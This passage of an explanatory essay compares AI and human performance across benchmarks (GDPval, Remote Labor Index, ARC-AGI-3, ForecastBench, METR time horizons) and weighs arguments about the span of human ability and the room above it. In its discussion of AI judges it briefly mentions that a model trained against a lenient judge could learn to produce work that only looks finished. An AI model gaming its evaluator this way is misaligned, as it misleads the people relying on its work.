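Newer models may also do better. Opus 5.5 outscored the best expert attempts in *TasteVal*, the study by Jaffe and Sherburn in which humans and models designed AI experiments. *TasteVal* gave both sides a stated problem and scored every solution numerically, but it didn't test whether a model can tell that an idea deserves another week of work or that its evidence is too weak to publish. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their own test with stronger models and more papers.

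An older study suggested that AI falls behind humans when a task takes long enough. On RE-Bench, a set of seven AI engineering problems, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still lists long tasks among the areas where humans are ahead. *TasteVal* gave humans and AI 40 hours of processor time each, and its results make that claim hard to defend for research problems with a numerical score.

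### Comparing finished documents

GDPval, a test by OpenAI, covers more ordinary work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Graders compared an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or drew 47% of comparisons with professionals on 220 of the tasks, while GPT-5 won or drew 38.8%, as CoinGeek reported. By December the top win rate was 70.9%, according to *GDPVAL*, a review by Arora (2025) that covers GPT-5.2.

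Counting draws as well as wins makes a model look better than it is. If two equally good professionals drew 20% of their comparisons, each would win 40% and have a win-or-draw rate of 60%. If the 70.9% includes draws, as the launch figures did, the professionals won the other 29.1%. The model won more often than they did as long as fewer than 41.8% of the comparisons were draws.

AI has therefore probably passed experienced professionals on these tasks, and the models released since December 2025 are better still. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But that compares two models and doesn't measure how far ahead of people either one is. GDPval also can't show whether AI has passed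 the best humans, because fourteen years of experience doesn't make someone one of the best in their occupation.

### Completing whole projects

AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company and drawing a floor plan. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work and the mean at 28.9.

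In one test, an AI system gets a client's brief and files for a project that a freelancer has completed. Three evaluators compare the system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best system managed 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier.

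Even Fable 5's better work had obvious faults. Its ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked carelessly made. For the floor plan, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

A good professional would also score below 100%, though, because they would sometimes do worse work than the freelancer whose version serves as the standard. To measure the human lead over the AI's 15.8%, the organisers would need to give some of the projects to a second freelancer. The lead may also be smaller now, because these results don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

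### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the explanation is that the tests give the AI system different amounts of detail. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* points out that GDPval tasks come with detailed descriptions, while the freelance projects use real clients' briefs, which leave out a lot. A system that follows instructions well but is bad at guessing what was left out will do better on GDPval.

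The two tests also cover different kinds of work. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio, and the worker has to operate professional software with a screen and a mouse. According to the Center for AI Safety, using software this way is still one of the weakest skills of today's agents.

Results also depend on how the work is judged. A grader choosing between two reports may forgive a weak paragraph, but a client can't use a video that stops halfway. If a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole project right about 35% of the time (0.9^10). When Scale Labs analyzed earlier systems' failures, it found incomplete work in 35.7% of the failed projects and poor quality in 45.6%.

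The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the low scores. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken the freelancers longer, so it doesn't summarise the results as a time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The models couldn't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs within minutes.

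Even very high scores on both tests wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained. In a real job, a worker has to find out what needs doing, get background information from colleagues and notice when the plan has changed.

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

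This is the most recent good evidence that humans lead at loosely defined work. It comes from a single organisation, which also set the standard. But the standard was the level of a competent employee, not the best person in the field, and the models still fell short of it.

### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

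The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of it.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have verified these figures, and they measure different things. A task that Claude led could still have needed a person to step in, so we can't tell from the two figures which company's AI is more independent. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the tasks that failed. If its system succeeded at 60% of tasks and needed help with half of those, it would complete only 30% alone.

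Neither figure compares AI with the best human researchers. A company might let Claude lead a project because Claude is cheaper or available immediately, even if a good employee would do it better.

The companies' figures can also be accurate even though the conference papers were rejected. Much of AI development consists of improving a specific measure, such as a model's speed or test score, and agents are good at that. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

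### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

Margondai and colleagues also say humans have a lasting advantage on novel problems, citing puzzles on which AI systems scored under 5% in 2025. The newest test in that series, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and gets a higher score for using fewer actions.

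ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The table gives Astra's scores at some of its reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
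|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The same model's best score is therefore either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives prominence only to the higher number. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. The other harness is arguably better for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers why they tried the last move and would probably also do much worse if they forgot everything except a few notes.

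With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The result shows that typical players no longer lead AI on this kind of unfamiliar problem, though the human lead looked very large in 2025. It can't show whether Astra has passed the best humans, because a very good player would also beat the median on most levels.

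### Housework

The human lead is much clearer in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. They count the human score as 100% because people do these tasks routinely. AI systems are therefore far behind the average person at this work.

This lead may be shrinking as well. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that robots controlled by Fable 5.2 had solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. The model also did better than most specialised robot-control systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. But the announcement doesn't compare these results with people's, and a few successful demonstrations don't show how often the robots fail.

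### Why AI's abilities are so uneven

In November 2026 the writer Ethan Mollick described Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found important areas where it was well behind people. He wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that these gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

The quality of feedback probably explains a lot of this. Software can check a chess game or a Lean proof, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them, but judging a research paper or a building plan takes an expert hours or days.

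AI judges would be a cheaper source of feedback, but they aren't yet reliable enough. When the Center for AI Safety built one for the freelance projects, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A model trained against such a judge could learn to produce work that only looks finished, like the bathroom picture. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. But both papers were bad, so we don't know whether the reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

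Developers' training choices matter too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee uses an index that combines many tests. It gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 is ahead at 167. If the gaps came only from a fixed limit of language models, we would expect the two leading models to have the same strengths.

Models also lack context that an employee takes for granted. Someone who has worked in an office for a year knows which figures are unreliable and what the manager rejected last time. Often nobody has written this down, so a model can't look it up.

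Limited memory makes this worse on long projects. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when it reaches that limit, the harness condenses the older material. Kirgis and colleagues think this is why their agents acknowledged some instructions early on, such as how long to spend exploring, and later ignored them. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much improving memory can help, at least in short games with fixed rules.

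Physical skills are a special case. Chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution made humans extremely good at moving around because our survival depended on it, but never made us good at chess. In their view, walking feels simple only because we are so good at it.

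AI may close the gaps gradually across many tasks rather than one at a time. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed more than 6,000 tasks. They found mostly steady improvement across tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they included only tasks that a language model can do in text, which leaves out much of the work where AI is furthest behind.

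## Arguments about the human range and the room above it

Predictions about how far AI will pull ahead of the best humans depend partly on theoretical arguments, because researchers can't test AI systems that don't exist yet. Some of these arguments concern the human range, the span from a beginner to the best human at a task. If this range is narrow, AI might cross it quickly. Other arguments concern the room above the best human. AI can't get far ahead at a task where the best humans already perform almost as well as possible.

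### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, gave the best-known version of the first argument in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). People usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line and put a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end. He pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimp's brain differs much more from theirs.

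He also argued that evolution did not adapt human brains to science. People have trillions of synapses but need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A mind built for science could therefore be far better at it than Einstein. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram when he saw it at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be way off on the right.

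The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and many readers concluded that AI would cross the human range very quickly. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) illustrates this conclusion with invented dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it might reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

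Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, replied with evidence from games. Programs took about four decades to go from beginner to champion at chess and about two at backgammon. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually. She found a few cases where AI made this kind of progress in years instead of decades, but most were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic. A general system that combined many gradually improving skills would probably improve gradually too.

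Grace also gave reasons why general AI might be different. One is that brains may gain more from extra size than chess programs do from extra hardware. The standard deviation of brain size between people is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size correlates at about 1/3 with intelligence, so a doubling would go with an increase of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence. Grace very roughly converted this into 300 Elo points at chess, compared with the 30 to 60 points a program gains from twice the hardware.

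The difference is probably smaller than that, because Stockfish gains about 99 points when its speed doubles. The calculation also extrapolates to a brain twice the normal size from a correlation among people whose brains differ by a few tens of percent. Grace herself calls the correlations problematic but suggestive.

### Why did AI cross the human range so slowly?

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and then found Grace's evidence convincing as well. His post looks for a way to reconcile them.

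Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations cause much of the variation between people. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the same way, people may differ a lot in ability even if it is very hard to make a brain better than Einstein's. Alexander thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, because a mouse still seems much further from an ordinary person than an ordinary person is from Einstein.

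Another possibility is that most people use very little of their brain's power on tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations per second. Weak chess players may be using their brains just as inefficiently, while masters have learned to use much more of theirs. The range in chess would then be wide even though everyone's brain is about equally powerful. But this doesn't explain driving, which uses abilities our brains evolved for. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

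AI may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car reacts in a split second but may cope badly with ice or with animals on the road, so its overall performance can stay within the human range for years. Alexander found it surprising that the average falls in that range so often. A commenter on Slate Star Codex answered that people compare humans with computers only where both have a chance, so nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets. This weakens Grace's evidence a little, because a task that AI mastered almost immediately would leave few contests for her to study.

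Finally, Yudkowsky's diagram could be wrong. Suppose that on some scale a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that starts at zero and gains 4 points a year would pass the chimp after 5 years and Einstein after 50, spending more than 37 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein.

We can't tell from brain measurements whether such a scale is realistic. The encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (5 compared with 3), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 compared with 2). Alexander also saw a worrying implication of a wide human range. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimps in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once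 the basic design works.

### Distance and time

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing distance with time. The time AI needs to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. Yudkowsky's diagram shows only distances, so AI would cross the range within days only if it were also improving very fast when it got there. Grace's records show that programs took a long time to cross the range, but not whether this was because the range is wide or because progress was slow.

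The distance also depends on which people we include. A beginner at Go differs from a champion mostly in training, so the range would be much narrower if everybody trained as hard as professionals do. One commenter in an online discussion roughly guessed that the median person could reach a fairly good amateur level with enough practice, which would leave about ten handicap stones between an unusually weak player and the best human. The commenter also guessed that doubling the size of a strong Go program's network was worth about one stone. If both guesses are right, ten doublings, which make the network about a thousand times as large, would cover the whole range.

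Programming contests fit this idea. Students at the informatics olympiad have all trained hard. One AI system scored near the middle of the field in 2024, and another outscored every student in 2026. That took two years, compared with 49 for chess, though this may be partly because companies now put far more money and effort into AI than anyone ever put into computer chess.

In 2025 Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. When someone wrote on social media that his diagram had been completely wrong, he replied that he had underestimated the distance. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, then started a discussion of this reply. He had long considered the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky being wrong about AI, and he wanted to know how the change affected Yudkowsky's other views.

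Another participant objected that the diagram was about how much intelligence is possible, and that nothing in recent years had changed that. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then wrote that Shlegeris had understood him correctly. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he hadn't meant the space above Einstein.

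So Yudkowsky was withdrawing a claim about time, although his first reply used the word "distance". He still believes there is a huge amount of room above the best humans. He also defended his timing a little, saying that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the lower end of the human range only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. Some participants remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from nearly useless at intellectual work to more powerful than humanity within days, weeks or months.

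For language models, that stronger claim looks wrong so far, and so does the idea that AI always needs decades. If we accept Yudkowsky's starting point of 2024, AI took about two years to go from the village idiot's level to disproving Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about unit distances. In the same two years, it did not become good enough at everyday work to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. How long AI takes to cross the human range seems to depend much more on the task than either side expected.

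### Does learning from people limit AI to their level?

Language models learn first from human writing, so some people conclude that they can't surpass the humans they imitate. In the 2025 discussion, a few participants used a milder version of this idea to explain why progress had been slower than Yudkowsky expected. The internet is full of ordinary writing, so a model can quickly learn to write like an ordinary person, but collecting enough examples of the best experts at work is much harder. Others replied that they saw no slowdown in measured performance.

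Imitation can exceed the human level, because a model can combine what many people know. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one judge. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

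This works only if the judges make different mistakes. If all three got their answers from the same newspaper, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority of three independent judges is right even less often, 35.2% of the time. People copy each other's mistakes, and a language model's repeated answers to the same question often share the same mistake, so a majority of 101 people or 101 such answers is far less reliable than a majority of 101 independent judges.

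Beating the best judge is also harder than beating the average one. If one of the three judges is right 80% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. It takes 17 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time to narrowly beat one who is right 80% of the time. A model that combines many people's knowledge could therefore surpass the best human, but it needs a lot of independent information or a way to tell who is more reliable.

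Predicting what people write can also be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large prime numbers in seconds and write down the result, followed by the two primes. To predict those primes, a model would have to factorise the result, which is far harder than multiplying. A scientific paper may report in one line what an experiment took a year to find. Current models can't predict most such lines, but they aren't limited by the writer's ability.

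### Learning from checked results

A model can learn things that no human could show it if there is a reliable way to check its results. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, training on those successes might raise the rate to 5%, which gives it five times as many successes to learn from in the next round. AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way, starting from random moves.

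But the model has to succeed occasionally. If it would solve a problem once in a trillion attempts, in practice it will never have a success to learn from. Developers can start with easier problems or human examples, which is one reason human writing is still useful.

The check also has to be quick and cheap. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. As the cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and improved the cars further. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because developers had to expand testing gradually for safety.

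They expect similar delays wherever AI has to experiment on people or organisations, as in drug testing or economic policy. Much of what companies know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately in each one, and privacy rules may prevent it from combining what it learns.

This is a good reason to expect slower progress where mistakes have serious consequences and results take years. It is weaker evidence about how good AI could eventually become, because human experts depend on the same slow results. A doctor sees the outcomes of perhaps thousands of patients in a career, while a system used in many hospitals could learn from millions if the hospitals were allowed to share data.

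### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is usually little room above the best humans. They expect AI to get as far ahead as it has in chess in only a few real tasks, those where human limitations matter unusually much. In their view, chess programs win because they are fast, and speed doesn't matter in most other areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. They believe that in many other areas chance limits how well anybody can do, and that people are already close to that limit.

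The Brier score gives a precise example of such a limit. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error. If p is 0.3, the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and no forecaster can expect a better score than that.

| Forecast for an event with a 30% chance | Forecaster's own error | Expected Brier score |
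|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.37 |

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 40% scores only 0.01 worse on average than a perfect forecaster. That small difference could still be worth a lot of money. If a prediction market also gives the event a 40% chance, a trader can pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The contract is worth 70 cents on average, so the trader can expect a profit of about 17% before fees.

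The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 30% is the best possible forecast for someone who follows the news, but a local document would show that the chance is 10% in half of such cases and 50% in the other half. For someone who reads the document, the irreducible error is 0.09 when the chance is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%. The average is 0.17 instead of 0.21, so 0.04 of the original error came from not having read the document. AI systems can read far more than people can, which could give them an advantage even over humans who make the best possible use of what they know.

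We can't tell from human scores how much of the remaining error is due to chance. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters scored 0.081, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. A perfect forecaster would score somewhere between 0 and about 0.081 on the same questions, so the superforecasters removed at least two thirds of the avoidable error, and possibly nearly all of it.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks people may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In a 2010 study that he co-wrote, prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football games and 6% less for film box office receipts. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are unusually unpredictable by design. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep the teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't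 want to watch a sport with a predictable winner. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than that of someone who always answers 50%. Metaculus' professionals beat that baseline by 0.13 on their questions, most of which are about geopolitics.

Alexander also tries to estimate the limit, using a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect score is 100. He uses three analogies:

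| If the best possible AI system beat the best humans by as much as … | Its score | Its average forecast for an event that will happen, when a market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets beat simple models in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
| the team Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess engines beat the best humans (about three pawns) | 85 | 62% |

Alexander makes clear that these are guesses, and the three-pawn figure depends on the rules of the match, since Leela can give grandmasters much larger handicaps in fast games. But the guesses show why both sides could be partly right. Going from 50% to 54% would be very useful to a trader, though many people would hardly notice it. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the top human forecasters.

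### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

To make their view testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They said this applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially if the humans have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

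They also admitted that it is unclear how much to allow for "well-known but minor human limitations", such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Neither prediction includes a deadline or a threshold for a meaningful lead. It is also unclear what counts as a simple tool. If the humans may use a strong AI forecaster, the prediction is almost impossible to disprove, because they could always copy its answer.

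The prediction that AI won't get meaningfully ahead of the best human forecasters has held so far. By summer 2026 the best AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench and Metaculus' professionals, which is consistent with the prediction. The 95% interval from Metaculus' spring tournament excludes a lead of more than 2.4 points for the bots. A lead of that size would have meant assigning about 2.4% more probability to what actually happened.

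However, AI would produce the same results if it were about to overtake the professionals, since it has to draw level first. The bots were 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and about level a year later. If they are 10 points ahead in 2027 or 2028, on geopolitical questions and against people who work together, the prediction will have failed.

A better test would help. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has an open invitation to the leading AI companies to compete with its superforecasters, but none has responded. It also argues that Metaculus' professionals aren't equivalent to Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams. Good Judgment sells those teams' forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but Narayanan and Kapoor do specifically mention teams in their prediction.

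Alexander considers forecasting a good test of the whole theory. If AI forecasting levels off at the level of the best humans, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near future. Reeves disagrees in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects less progress in AI forecasting than Alexander does, but thinks Alexander gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit even if forecasting turns out to have a large irreducible error. Reeves seems right about this, because a limit caused by chance in elections is not evidence of a limit in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not.

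The persuasion prediction hasn't had a proper test. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues put only people's opinions and a £1 bonus at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence from an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants could give a £20 bonus to charity. They point out that people often donate voluntarily. Testing their prediction would mean trying to talk people into something that clearly harms them, which would be hard to do ethically unless the stakes were very small.

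The experiments still count against the broader claim that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, because elite debaters achieved only about two thirds of AI's effect. AI's lead also seems to have come mostly from writing more text, faster, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed is irrelevant in most areas. It would be hard for them to dismiss slow typing as a minor human limitation if it reduces the effect by a third. Their claim about persuasion will be more plausible if most of AI's lead disappears in spoken conversation.

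Narayanan and Kapoor have debated their critics in public. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, rejects six of their theses and links to three debates between the two sides. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published a response to the 2026 results on forecasting and persuasion.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

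Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, which underlies any diagram that puts a mouse, a chimp and Einstein on one line. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and technology.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the objection. It describes general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many different goals in many different environments. To turn that ability into one number, someone has to list the tasks, decide how much each one counts and combine the results. The many reasonable ways to do this can rank the same two minds differently.

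For example, suppose an AI system scores 95 for mathematics and 40 for managing a project, while a person scores 60 and 70. If the two tasks count equally, the AI system leads by 67.5 to 65. If mathematics counts for 30% and management for 70%, the person leads by 67 to 56.5. Neither choice of weights is obviously wrong.

A single scale of intelligence works better among humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The same may not be true of AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas, poor ones in others, and surprising mistakes even where it is usually excellent. For example, the Go program KataGo can beat professionals but still lose to a trick that an amateur would see coming. On their view, neither such a mistake nor a high score on an IQ test settles whether a system has general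 intelligence.

If one system is better than another at every task on the list, it comes out ahead whatever weights we give the tasks. A person beats a mouse at nearly every intellectual task we care about, so we can say that the person is more intelligent without defining an exact scale. But without one, we can't say how many times more intelligent the person is, or whether the gap is larger than the one between an ordinary person and Einstein. That makes Yudkowsky's claim about distance hard to test as he stated it, even if he is right that minds could be far better than ours at science.

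Bostrom avoids part of this problem by defining superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't require a single score, but someone still has to decide which domains are of interest and what counts as greatly exceeding humans in each. AI could be far ahead of the best mathematicians for years and still not meet the definition if it remained worse than a competent employee at running a project.

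## Extending trend lines, and how that goes wrong

None of the arguments about the human range gives a date. To get one, people usually take a measure of AI ability, work out how fast it has grown and assume that it will keep growing in the same way. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a measure with several years of results.
2. Fit a curve to the results. For AI this is often an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals.
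3. Choose a score that represents some level of human performance.
4. Extend the curve to that score and read off the date.
5. State how uncertain the date is.

These steps produced the projection that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around November 2026. Many predictions that AI will soon do weeks or months of work on its own use a different measure, the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

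### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who proposed the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a mixture of software and AI research tasks. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, these people earned extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

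AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task as long as the horizon, t / H is 1 and the chance is ½. The researchers choose the H and k that best fit the model's successes and failures.

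The hours are how long a task takes a person. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and it will also fail some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

METR's time horizon compares AI with skilled humans, not the best ones. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's task times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A 12-hour task might therefore take the right specialist 72 minutes. However long the horizon gets, it can't show that AI has passed that specialist.

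### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose we want to know when a model will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. The number of doublings required is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

We also need a doubling time, and estimates vary. The original was about seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and got 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months.

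The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how many months it takes to reach 167 hours from each of these figures.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
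| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The middle row gives January 2027, May 2027 or about May 2028. The dates in the table run from June 2026 to January 2029, and all of them assume that growth stays exponential.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. METR publishes horizons at 80% success as well, and Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Going from 4 hours to 167 takes 5.4 doublings, or about 16, 22 or 38 months at the same three rates. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which is at least two doublings above the 80% figure.

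If the ratio between the two horizons is four, k is 1 in the formula above, and the 99% horizon is H / 99. A user who can accept only one failure in a hundred could then trust a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. Reaching a month-long horizon at 99% would take 6.6 more doublings than at 50%, or over two more years at four months per doubling. Nobody has good data on such high success rates, so these figures are only what the formula implies.

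### How reliable is the trend?

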